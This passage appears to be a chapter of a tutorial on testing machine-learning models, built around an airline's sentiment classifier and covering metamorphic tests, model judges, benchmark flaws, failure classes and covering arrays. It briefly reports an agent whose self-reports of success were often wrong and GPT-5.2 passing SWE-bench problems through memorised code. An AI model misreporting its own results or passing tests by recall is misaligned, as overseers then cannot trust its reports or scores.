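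Conversely, a model can satisfy a rule without being any good. For example, a model that labels every message "neutral" passes all invariance tests, and every directional test that only rules out a move in the wrong direction. To catch such a model, the airline needs minimum functionality tests whose correct answer is positive or negative, or directional tests that require the output to change.

Real models have a milder version of this problem. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, BERT mislabelled nearly all the short neutral sentences but failed only 7.6% of the location swaps. Google's service did far better on the neutral sentences but far worse on the swaps, so a team that ran only the location test would have chosen BERT over it.

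Cho and colleagues measured how many errors invariance and similar rules, known as metamorphic relations, miss. They applied 36 of these rules to labeled inputs and compared the verdicts with the labels. In about 27% of cases, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the rule still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the model broke the rule. The rules caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers.

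Some of those "wrong" answers were acceptable but worded differently from the label, particularly in a task where the model named the relationship between two people or things. Sentiment analysis has less of this problem, but the result was similar, with 13% of cases wrong and unnoticed and 5% wrong and flagged. The rules also raised an alarm in about 11% of all cases where the original answer was right. Some of those alarms point to real errors on the altered input, which a check against the original labels cannot find.

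### Language models and false alarms

Language models released since CheckList do much better on simple negation but still fail tests of this kind. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions. They altered each input in several ways and checked whether the new answer related to the old one as expected. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the sentiment tests, depending on the type of change, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. Gemini scored lowest when a phrase like "Not sure how it was like before but now" was added before the message.

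With 50 messages, each failure lowers the score by two percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. Newer models have also replaced both, and these scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

Some failures are clearly the model's fault. Gemini answered that the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but changed its answer when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped. It is less clear that GPT-4o was wrong to label "This software is very complicated" as negative and "This software is very complex" as neutral. The distinction is reasonable, since some people pay extra for complex software.

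Adding "She thinks" to "The traffic is heavy" changed the model's label from negative to neutral. Racharak and colleagues suggest this may reveal gender stereotyping. But the added words also turn the sentence into a report of someone's opinion, which alone could explain the change. Comparing the labels for "She thinks" and "He thinks" would separate the two explanations.

Negation produced the lowest scores on the yes/no questions, at 66% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini when the prompt had no background facts or worked examples. The negation rule is unclear because its formula requires the opposite answer after the change, but the published example replaces "common" with "not uncommon", which means much the same thing. A tester who applied the formula to that question would mark a correct answer as wrong.

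Cho and colleagues did a much larger check of how common false alarms are. They applied their 36 relations to sentiment analysis and three other language tasks, using GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. Of 561,267 tests, 18% violated the relation being tested. They then read 967 of these violations, choosing equal numbers for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real errors and 38% false alarms. That false alarm rate is within the range of 0% to 57% that earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language reported.

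Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One program was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" and turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Synonyms were a problem in sentiment analysis, because "superb" is stronger than "great", so a higher score may be correct when one replaces the other.

Other false alarms arose when the software compared outputs. For free text, Cho and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two answers were, and treated them as equivalent above a score of 0.8. This method sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are true. The airline can avoid most of these errors by testing a model that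 returns one of three fixed labels.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a single violation may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues reran every test that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because most of the failures recurred in a majority of runs. That seems optimistic for anyone who has to act on an individual failure. Testers can guard against chance failures by running the original and altered messages several times each and comparing how often each label appears.

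### Generated images that lose their label

The same problem arises when a program generates new test images. Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five such programs in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Each takes an image with a known label and changes it until a classifier gives a different answer. The program reports this as a failure on the assumption that the original label still applies.

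Riccio and Tonella describe two ways in which the assumption that an altered image keeps its original label can fail. The image may be invalid, meaning that a person cannot confidently assign it any of the classifier's labels. Or it may be valid but no longer match its original label, as when a 5 comes to look like a 1. The label 1 is then correct, and the reported failure is false.

They recruited 220 people through an online marketplace and showed each image to two of them. The table shows results for photographs of house numbers, all of which originally showed the digit 5. The last column is the product of the other two and gives how many reported failures were real among the images on which the two people agreed.

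| Generator | Valid images | Valid images that were still a 5 | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

Sinvad's results show why testers need to check both that a generated image is recognisable and that it has kept its label. Sinvad produces images by adjusting the internal representation of a network that has learned to generate house numbers. The images look like house numbers, but a small adjustment can easily turn one digit into another. DeepXplore changes the pixels directly, for example by brightening the picture or covering a patch of it. Its images were less often recognisable, but those that people could read had usually kept their label.

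The programs did better on other images. On average, 79% of valid handwritten digits and 93% of valid photographs from ImageNet kept their original label. The ImageNet figure is based on only 20 images per program, all of which began as images of pizza.

Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects any image whose reconstruction is too poor. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. They rejected many legible handwritten digits because the background was not completely black, and accepted some ImageNet pictures that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. They also can't detect when an image no longer matches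 its original label, because a clear 1 is a valid house number even if the original image showed a different digit.

### Comparing models and using judges

Another way to test without labels is to give the same input to several models and compare their outputs. If a message has only one correct label and two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore searched for images on which classifiers disagreed, but Riccio and Tonella modified it to test one classifier at a time.

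Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. One of the CheckList tests used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Microsoft's and Amazon's services wrongly labelled all of them negative, and Google's mislabelled 90.4% the same way. Comparing the three would therefore have missed the error in about nine sentences in ten. RoBERTa made this mistake on 7.2% of the sentences, so adding it to the comparison would have exposed most of the errors. The method works best with models that are likely to fail in different ways, and someone still has to decide which model is right when they disagree.

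Human judges do not always agree on what is right. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two people who looked at each handwritten digit agreed on whether it was valid at least 93% of the time. For house numbers, agreement ranged from 68% to 76%, depending on the generator. Riccio and Tonella discarded the disputed images, which is reasonable when measuring the generators but leaves out the cases that were hardest to judge. For some inputs, it is better for the oracle to accept more than one answer. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' test for "The food is not poor" accepts either positive or neutral.

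Language models can judge outputs more cheaply than people can. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, use one as part of an oracle for software agents that operate a computer. There may be many correct ways to open a program and search for some text, so a fixed list of expected screens would fail good runs. Their method learns which screens matter:

1. A tester records a few runs known to be correct, as sequences of screenshots.
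2. Software merges screenshots that show the same state. Simple image measurements settle the clear cases, and a language model decides the rest. It should ignore a different time on the clock but notice a different error message.
3. The software keeps only the states that every successful path passes through. A loading screen that appears in some runs but not others drops out.
4. A new run passes if it reaches all the remaining states in the right order and ends in the right one.

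After learning from three correct runs, the system gave the right verdict on all 25 others, 14 of which had failed. The agent's own reports of whether it had succeeded were 82.2% accurate. This suggests that an agent should not be the only judge of its own work, but the evidence is limited. The researchers deliberately created the product bug by omitting the software extension the agent was supposed to use, and this fault is probably easier to detect than most real ones. They also mention only two runs that the agent misjudged. If those were its only errors, its accuracy would be 92%, not 82.2%.

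The test measured the whole system, so it does not show how often the language model was right about a pair of screenshots. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should first compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of the same outputs. As with the roles in Rehan's method, the judge should preferably be a different model from the one under test.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Even tests that experts have reviewed can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for comparing AI models, each based on a real fault in an open-source project. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and has to write a repair. The oracle is a set of tests that the model cannot see. Some fail on the original code and pass once the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. To choose the 500 problems in 2024, OpenAI had three software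 engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

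- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the description did not mention. One set of tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, so a repair that worked perfectly but used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra behaviour. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the repairs of two others.
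- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose to audit 138 of the 500 problems because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed. The audit would also have been less likely to find tests that were too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

The tests had met the usual standard of test-driven development, failing before the original programmer's repair and passing after it. They could therefore detect the fault and accept one correct solution, but they might still reject others, because a test based on a single solution can easily check for accidental details of it.

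Flawed tests can also favour a model that has already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a published version of the software, so its pass on that problem is evidence of memory at least as much as of programming skill.

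OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that set as well and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, including tests that were too strict.

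## Kinds of failure a test can target

A tester with a reliable oracle still has to decide what kind of failure to look for, because different kinds appear under different conditions. A mistake in the training program may show up within seconds on a single batch of messages, while poor results for one group of customers show up only when someone examines that group's messages separately. The eight classes below are based on these differences. A single wrong label can belong to several classes, so assigning a failure to a class means proposing a cause that a further test can support or rule out.

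### Errors in the data or the training code

Some models fail because of a mistake in the data preparation or the training program. An engineer might replace the last layer of a network after setting up the optimiser. The optimiser then keeps adjusting the old layer, and the new one never learns. The program doesn't crash, and the loss still falls because the other layers improve. According to *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding errors in training that is split across many processors, the loss curve of a faulty run can look much like that of a correct one.

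A model trained this way is easy to confuse with one that lacks a capability, but the remedies differ. Here the engineer can correct the mistake and retrain on the same messages, while a missing capability usually requires different data or a different design.

Engineers can look for such mistakes before they pay for a full training run. For the airline, four checks would take a few minutes:

- The model returns three probabilities for each message, and they add up to 1.
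- No message appears in both the training data and the held-out set. Ziyou Yan (2020), in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, joins the two tables, deletes duplicate rows and checks that the number of rows has not changed.
- The loss starts near the right value. A common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An untrained model should give each of three labels a probability of about 1/3, so its loss should be about −ln(1/3) = 1.10. A much higher value suggests that the starting weights are too large.
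- The model can memorise a small batch. An engineer trains it repeatedly on ten messages, and the loss should fall almost to zero, because a network with millions of weights can easily store ten answers.

Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, combined 18 checks of this kind into a tool that typically runs in about a second. To evaluate it, Gwardys inserted faults of 17 types, one at a time, into 191 working models from design families that were not used to develop the tool. Gwardys counted a fault as detected by a tool only if that tool raised no alarm on the same model without the fault.

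| Method | Inserted faults detected | Unmodified models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring the first 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest, an older set of checks | 40% | 24% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Running one training step | 0% | 0% |

Checking that a model can fit one batch, a commonly recommended test, misses most of these faults because they don't stop the loss from falling. For example, a network that ignores half of its input can still memorise a batch of ten messages.

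The 78% probably overstates what the tool would catch in practice, since Gwardys both wrote the tool and chose the faults. In two independent collections of real bugs, few were of a kind that any check on an untrained model could find: 3 of 28 bugs that programmers had described on the forum Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 silent training errors from another source. Of these six, the tool flagged every one that Gwardys could reproduce.

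These tests also don't check whether the labels are correct. If someone had swapped "positive" and "negative" throughout the airline's data, the model would still return valid probabilities, start with a loss of 1.10 and memorise ten wrong answers. Someone has to read a sample of the labelled messages to find that mistake.

### A missing capability

A model lacks a capability if it cannot do something the task requires, such as handling negation, even in simple examples. CheckList's minimum functionality tests target this kind of failure. They work best when each sentence has a control. If a model labels both "The crew was helpful" and "The crew was not helpful" as positive, negation is the likely problem. If it also gets the first sentence wrong, the tester should check for other causes first.

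The clearest example so far is BERT's failure on 74% of generated negation sentences. Newer language models also scored lowest on negation when Racharak and colleagues gave them yes/no questions.

Passing such a test shows that the model can handle sentences like those in the test, but it may still fail on "I can't claim that anybody was unhelpful." A model can also pass a badly built suite by using the wrong rule. If every negative sentence in the suite contains "not" and no positive one does, a model can pass by labelling any sentence with "not" as negative. It will then mislabel "The food is not poor."

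### Sensitivity to irrelevant changes

A model can get an input wrong because it lacks a capability. It can also answer correctly, then change its answer when a typo, blurring or rewording alters the input but not the correct answer. Invariance tests check for this second kind of failure on individual inputs. With labelled data, a tester can instead alter a whole held-out set and measure how many more errors the model makes.

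*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, including electronic noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the set.

Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that network f mislabels under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares that network with AlexNet:

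CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

Dividing a network's errors on each corruption type by AlexNet's puts easy and difficult corruptions on a similar scale. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 types. A relative version subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it measures how much error the corruption adds.

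| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error was only 23% lower. Corruption added slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, so ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images came from its higher clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but did better on both corruption measures, so a team choosing between them by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust model.

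Hendrycks and Dietterich also checked consistency, using sequences in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. As images gradually changed size, a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time.

These networks had learned only from clean ImageNet pictures, but today's models learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and JPEG compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C can therefore no longer show whether a model copes with unfamiliar distortions or has merely seen its distortions in training. Their six new distortions were difficult for models including Gemini and GPT-4o, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a related problem with CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images. Only two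 of 19 corruptions, both forms of noise, reduced accuracy consistently across different versions of the network.

A good score shows robustness only to the changes in the benchmark. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no images that are shifted, rotated or have part of the object covered. Its corruptions also don't depend on the model being tested, so a good average score is little evidence of robustness to alterations that an attacker has chosen to cause errors.

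### A subgroup hidden by the average

A model may do badly on one type of unaltered input. If that type is rare, the failure barely changes the average score. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification when nobody has labelled the subgroup. This kind of failure resembles a missing capability, but the tester defines it by which inputs go wrong and may not know why they do.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays, but 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. The model missed about 12 fractures, and about four of those were among the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. With only 38 images, one more or one fewer miss would change the 90% by almost three percentage points.

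Their most worrying example was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

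A chest drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, and 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected treated patients, while the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

To test for such a failure, someone sets a minimum score for each subgroup and labels enough examples to measure it. The difficulty is knowing which subgroups to define. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three approaches:

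- Experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. They found the hip fracture result this way, but experts can only list what they think of.
- An expert looks through the model's errors for a pattern. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Rare subgroups are easy to overlook.
- A program groups images that have similar representations inside the network, and people inspect the groups with the most errors. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method hardly separated the subgroups at all.

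How to choose subgroups remains an open problem, and a model that passes on every listed subgroup may still fail on one that nobody has listed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures in medical imaging that concentrate on groups missing from the available records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why automatic grouping may miss them too. Training tends to make a network discard details that don't help with the task, such as how a scanner produced an image, and a program can't group images by details the network has discarded.

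### Reliance on a shortcut

Like other subgroup results, the chest drain result shows where the model fails, but it also suggests why. Most of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, which is easy to see, so the model could score well by looking for one. That would be a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under more demanding conditions.

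Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' figures don't quite prove this explanation, because collapsed lungs without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see, since doctors don't drain every small one. A test for a shortcut has to separate the cue from the right answer. Here, a tester could edit the drain out of an image, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model's score for pneumothorax falls.

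Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

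They built this example to fail, and note that a convolutional network, which has a different structure, could not have taken this shortcut. But they also describe a real model that detected pneumonia on X-rays and did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

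Shortcuts can also occur in models that use tables of numbers. On his blog, jeremyjordan.me, the engineer Jeremy Jordan describes a model that predicts a higher price when a house becomes smaller. The data don't record where each house is, and small homes are more common in cities, where prices are higher. A directional test would reveal the shortcut even if the model's average error looked fine.

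Language models can use memory in a similar way. GPT-5.2's memory of published code helped it pass a public programming problem, but would not help with code it had never seen.

A test that rules out one shortcut does not rule out others. In the example with stars and moons, the moons were also smaller, so a network could tell the shapes apart by counting white pixels. Moving the shapes around would not expose that rule, so a tester would also have to vary their size. Models with the same held-out accuracy may even rely on different rules.

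### Changed inputs and changed meanings

A model can also get worse while its weights and its training data stay the same, because the inputs have changed. The probability of a message x together with its correct label y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often the message occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each label is to be right for it. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) changes, which can happen in several ways.

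- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The airline's new web form, which brought in more negations, is an example.
- In label shift, the labels become more or less common, but messages with a given label look the same as before. During a strike, complaints may double without customers wording them differently.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. After a scandal about lost luggage, "Great job with the bags" may become a standard joke.

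*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs over time, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs.

The same calculation as for the web form applies to the hip fracture model, which missed 10% of subtle fractures and about 1.4% of the others, or 1.9% overall. If it moved to a clinic where half of the fractures were subtle, and detected each kind equally well there, it would miss

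0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.4% = 5.7%,

which is three times as many. A tester who has failure rates for each type of input can make this calculation before the move. Without them, the only option is to label a fresh sample.

Concept shift is harder to detect. Suppose that 4% of the airline's messages contain the luggage phrase and that the model always labels them positive. If the proportion of these messages that are sincere falls from 90% to 20%, the failure rate rises by 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. But the messages and the model's outputs may look exactly as they did before. In that case, a monitor that compares only messages and outputs can't detect the change, so someone has to label recent messages.

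Shift is easily confused with regression, in which the model itself has changed. The airline can tell them apart by rerunning the model on a fixed set of old messages. If the answers differ by more than random variation, something in the system has changed. This check is particularly useful when another company supplies the language model. Zhou notes that a provider may release a new version, or someone may update the documents the model consults, without any change to the airline's code.

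Passing a test on a recent sample is evidence only about the period the sample came from, because customers' language can change afterward, for example when they start a new joke the following week.

### Inputs outside the conditions of use

After a shift, the system still receives inputs it should handle. Other inputs fall outside its conditions of use, such as a job application sent to the airline's complaints address. None of the three labels is really correct for the application, and the system should pass it to a person. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, it should refuse or redirect the request, even if it could give correct medical advice.

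Some official definitions don't make this distinction. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes a draft international standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, this definition requires the airline's model to perform equally well on job applications, even though it has no task to do with them.

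Inputs outside the conditions of use are also different from unfamiliar ones. A blurred photograph may be unlike anything in the training data but still be within a camera's conditions of use. Conversely, job applications may be outside a language model's conditions of use even if its training data included thousands of them. If a team uses a tool that detects unfamiliar inputs to decide what is in scope, the tool will therefore reject some inputs that are in scope and accept some that are not.

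Such detectors have trouble even with their own task, as Riccio and Tonella's automatic validators did. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes detectors that find obvious outliers but miss subtle differences in how a scanner took an image, even when those differences make the model less accurate.

The test for this class is a set of out-of-scope inputs that the assistant should refuse or transfer to a person. It should also include similar inputs that are in scope, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would pass. The airline could pair a job application with a complaint from an employee who was travelling as a passenger. Passing the test doesn't show how the assistant would handle kinds of irrelevant request that the testers didn't imagine.

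### Faults between components

A system can fail even when every component passes its own tests. The airline's model and its function for removing web addresses may both work, but messages from a new mobile app might reach the model without passing through the function. The result could be serious, since adding web addresses and user names changed the output of some of the commercial services that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. An integration test that starts in the app could catch this failure.

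Faults of this kind resemble errors in the training code, but they may appear only after training, when the model runs with other software. Gwardys found a real fault near the boundary between the two in GCViT, an image classifier in a public library. The classifier gave different results for an image depending on which others were in the same batch, because a single line of code sometimes matched one image with information from another. When Gwardys ran images alone and then in batches of four, the network's raw scores, which had an average size of 0.21, differed by up to 0.01. For a comparable network, the difference was at most 0.0000001. These figures don't show how often a label would change. A team that tested only one image at a time would miss the problem, which could then appear in service when the server groups images to save time.

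The software that runs a model can also change its outputs. A compiler rewrites the model's calculations to run faster, and *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines compiler bugs that produce wrong results without an error message. Testers can run the model on the same inputs with and without the compiler and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

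Language models usually run with other software, which Zhou divides into guardrails that block forbidden requests, orchestration that manages the model's instructions and sources, and the surrounding application. Testing each layer separately would miss a failure in which a guardrail correctly blocks a request but the application displays an earlier answer instead of the refusal.

Some failures can be found only when a model is in use, even after complete testing before release. Zhang and colleagues give lost data and delayed calls as examples of conditions that tests on stored data cannot reproduce.

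### A hard case: sarcasm from one region

Suppose the airline learns that its model often labels sarcastic complaints from India as positive. One of them is "Wonderful planning, only my suitcase reached Delhi." This failure could be classed as a missing capability, a hidden subgroup or almost any of the other kinds.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is realistic. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark on which models did worse on varieties such as Indian English than on varieties such as Australian English, especially with sarcasm. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) also found differences between varieties in sentiment analysis. Models in that study generally did better on longer texts, so the airline should compare messages of similar length.

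A sensible start is to label several hundred messages of each kind and compare the failure rates. These figures are invented:

| Messages from | Sincere | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 4% | 15% |

This confirms a subgroup failure. If 5% of messages come from India and 10% of those are sarcastic, sarcastic messages from India make up 0.5% of the total. Reducing their failure rate from 60% to 15% would lower the overall rate by only 0.005 × 45 = 0.225 percentage points, which explains why nobody noticed the failure.

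A test of sarcasm detection needs sincere messages as well as sarcastic ones, because otherwise a model that called every message sarcastic would get a perfect score. *Nek Minit* (2025), which examined sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, used only sarcastic texts for detection because it focused mainly on explaining them.

The figures also help narrow down the cause. If the model couldn't handle sarcasm at all, it should do badly on sarcasm from every country. It might still lack the knowledge needed for Indian sarcasm, which the airline could check with short, unmistakable examples written by Indian customers. A simple shortcut, such as treating the word "Delhi" as a sign of praise, should also cause errors on sincere complaints from India, but the model fails on these no more often than on sincere complaints from elsewhere. It could still rely on such a cue when the other words are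 ambiguous. A tester can check this by replacing "Delhi" with "Dublin" in the sarcastic messages and seeing whether the model labels more of them correctly.

That leaves several other diagnoses, and each needs its own test:

- The training labels may be wrong. People unfamiliar with Indian English may have taken the sarcasm literally, and the model learned from them. The airline can ask Indian speakers to relabel a sample of the training messages.
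- The model may be sensitive to regional wording. Someone can rewrite each complaint in another variety of English, keep the sarcasm, and compare the labels.
- The inputs may have changed. If the model always failed on 60% of these messages but there used to be very few of them, the frequencies have shifted. If customers have begun to use an old compliment as an insult, its meaning has shifted. Labelling messages from before and after the complaints began would distinguish the two.
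- The messages may be outside the conditions of use. Some customers may mix Hindi and English, while the airline tested the model only for English. It then has to decide whether to extend the system or send those messages to a person.
- Another component may have removed a clue. If a mobile app deletes emoji, a tester can run the model on the message as the customer typed it and as it arrived. This explanation may be less likely than it sounds, because one study in the 2025 survey found that emoji tended to strengthen the sentiment of a text and seldom reversed it.

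It makes sense to check the app first, because that takes an afternoon, and the labels next, because wrong labels would make most of the other tests unreliable. More than one diagnosis may be right. If the airline skipped these tests and added sarcastic messages from India to the training data, it might accidentally fix a labelling error, but not an app that deletes part of the message.

### Tests for each class

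| Class of failure | Test that exposes it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the data or training code | Checks before training, such as fitting one small batch, and rereading a sample of labels | Faults that still let the loss fall, and wrong labels outside the sample |
| Missing capability | Simple examples with known answers, each with a control | Harder examples, and tricks that happen to fit the suite |
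| Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | Invariance tests, or altered copies of a labelled set | Other changes, combinations of changes, and deliberate attacks |
| Hidden subgroup | A separate failure rate and limit for each subgroup | Subgroups that nobody has defined, or with too few examples |
| Shortcut | Inputs in which the cue and the right answer no longer go together | Other cues |
| Changed frequencies | Failure rates for each type of input, weighted by the new frequencies | Types that nobody measured, and later changes |
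| Changed link between input and answer | A freshly labelled sample of recent inputs | Changes after the sample |
| Inputs outside the conditions of use | Out-of-scope inputs that the system should refuse or pass on, with similar in-scope ones | Kinds of input that nobody imagined |
| Faults between components | Tests through the whole system, and comparisons of the model's outputs alone and in service | Rare delays, lost data, and later changes to any component |

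## Choosing the test cases

The airline now has a type of test for each class of failure, but it still has to choose the messages. Its conditions of use might be "comments and complaints in English that customers send to this airline", which covers far more messages than anyone could label. How the airline picks a sample affects which failures it finds and what the pass rate means.

### From conditions of use to a suite

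A tester starts by listing the factors that vary between messages and might affect the model's answer. Old messages, earlier failures and customer service staff are good sources. The tester then divides each factor into levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Subject | Food, delay, luggage, safety |
| Wording | Plain, negated, sarcastic, mixed praise and blame |
| English | British, American, Indian, second-language |
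| Channel | Email, web form, app, social media |
| Typing errors | None, one, two, three |

One level from each factor makes a cell, such as plain comments about food in British English, sent by email with no typing errors.

It is hard to know how finely to divide. For systems such as obstacle detection for trains, Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes dividing until all inputs in a class are likely to have the same failure rate. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice and recommends dividing as finely as the tester can. But each division leaves fewer labelled messages per cell, so the airline should split a level only if it expects the two parts to have different failure rates.

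The next step is to rank failures by harm. If the model labels a complaint about a broken seat belt as positive, staff may never read it, whereas labelling praise for the coffee as neutral does little damage. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) recommend using such a ranking to decide what to test and fix first. They compare a self-driving car that misclassifies a can on the street with one that misclassifies a pedestrian.

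The tester also has to choose perturbations, which are alterations that software makes to an input, and decide how strong to make them. Typing errors are the only perturbation in the table, since the other factors describe messages as customers wrote and sent them. As with other invariance tests, someone should read a sample of the altered messages to check that the correct label is still clear, even at the strongest level.

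Each cell needs more than one message. If the model mislabels 10% of the messages in a cell, a single message has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem. With 30 messages, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

Finally, the airline sets the pass thresholds before it sees any results. It might allow three errors in 30 for most cells and none for safety complaints. It also needs a rule for the whole suite, because some cells may fail by chance. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 5% in every cell, which the airline considers acceptable. A cell that allows three errors still has a 6% chance of failing, and with 16 such cells there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. The airline could decide in advance to retest any failed cell on 30 new messages, because if it decides afterwards, it may retest only the failures it finds inconvenient.

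### Sixteen cells out of 1,024

Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. At 30 messages per cell, the airline would have to label 30,720 messages. Combinatorial testing uses fewer cells because the suite only has to include every combination of levels for each pair of factors. A list of cells that does this is called a covering array.

There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 pairs. Each cell contains 10 pairs, so at least 16 cells are necessary. The following 16 are enough:

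| Subject | Wording | English | Channel | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Plain | British | Email | 0 |
| Food | Negated | American | App | 3 |
| Food | Sarcastic | Indian | Social media | 1 |
| Food | Mixed | Second-language | Web form | 2 |
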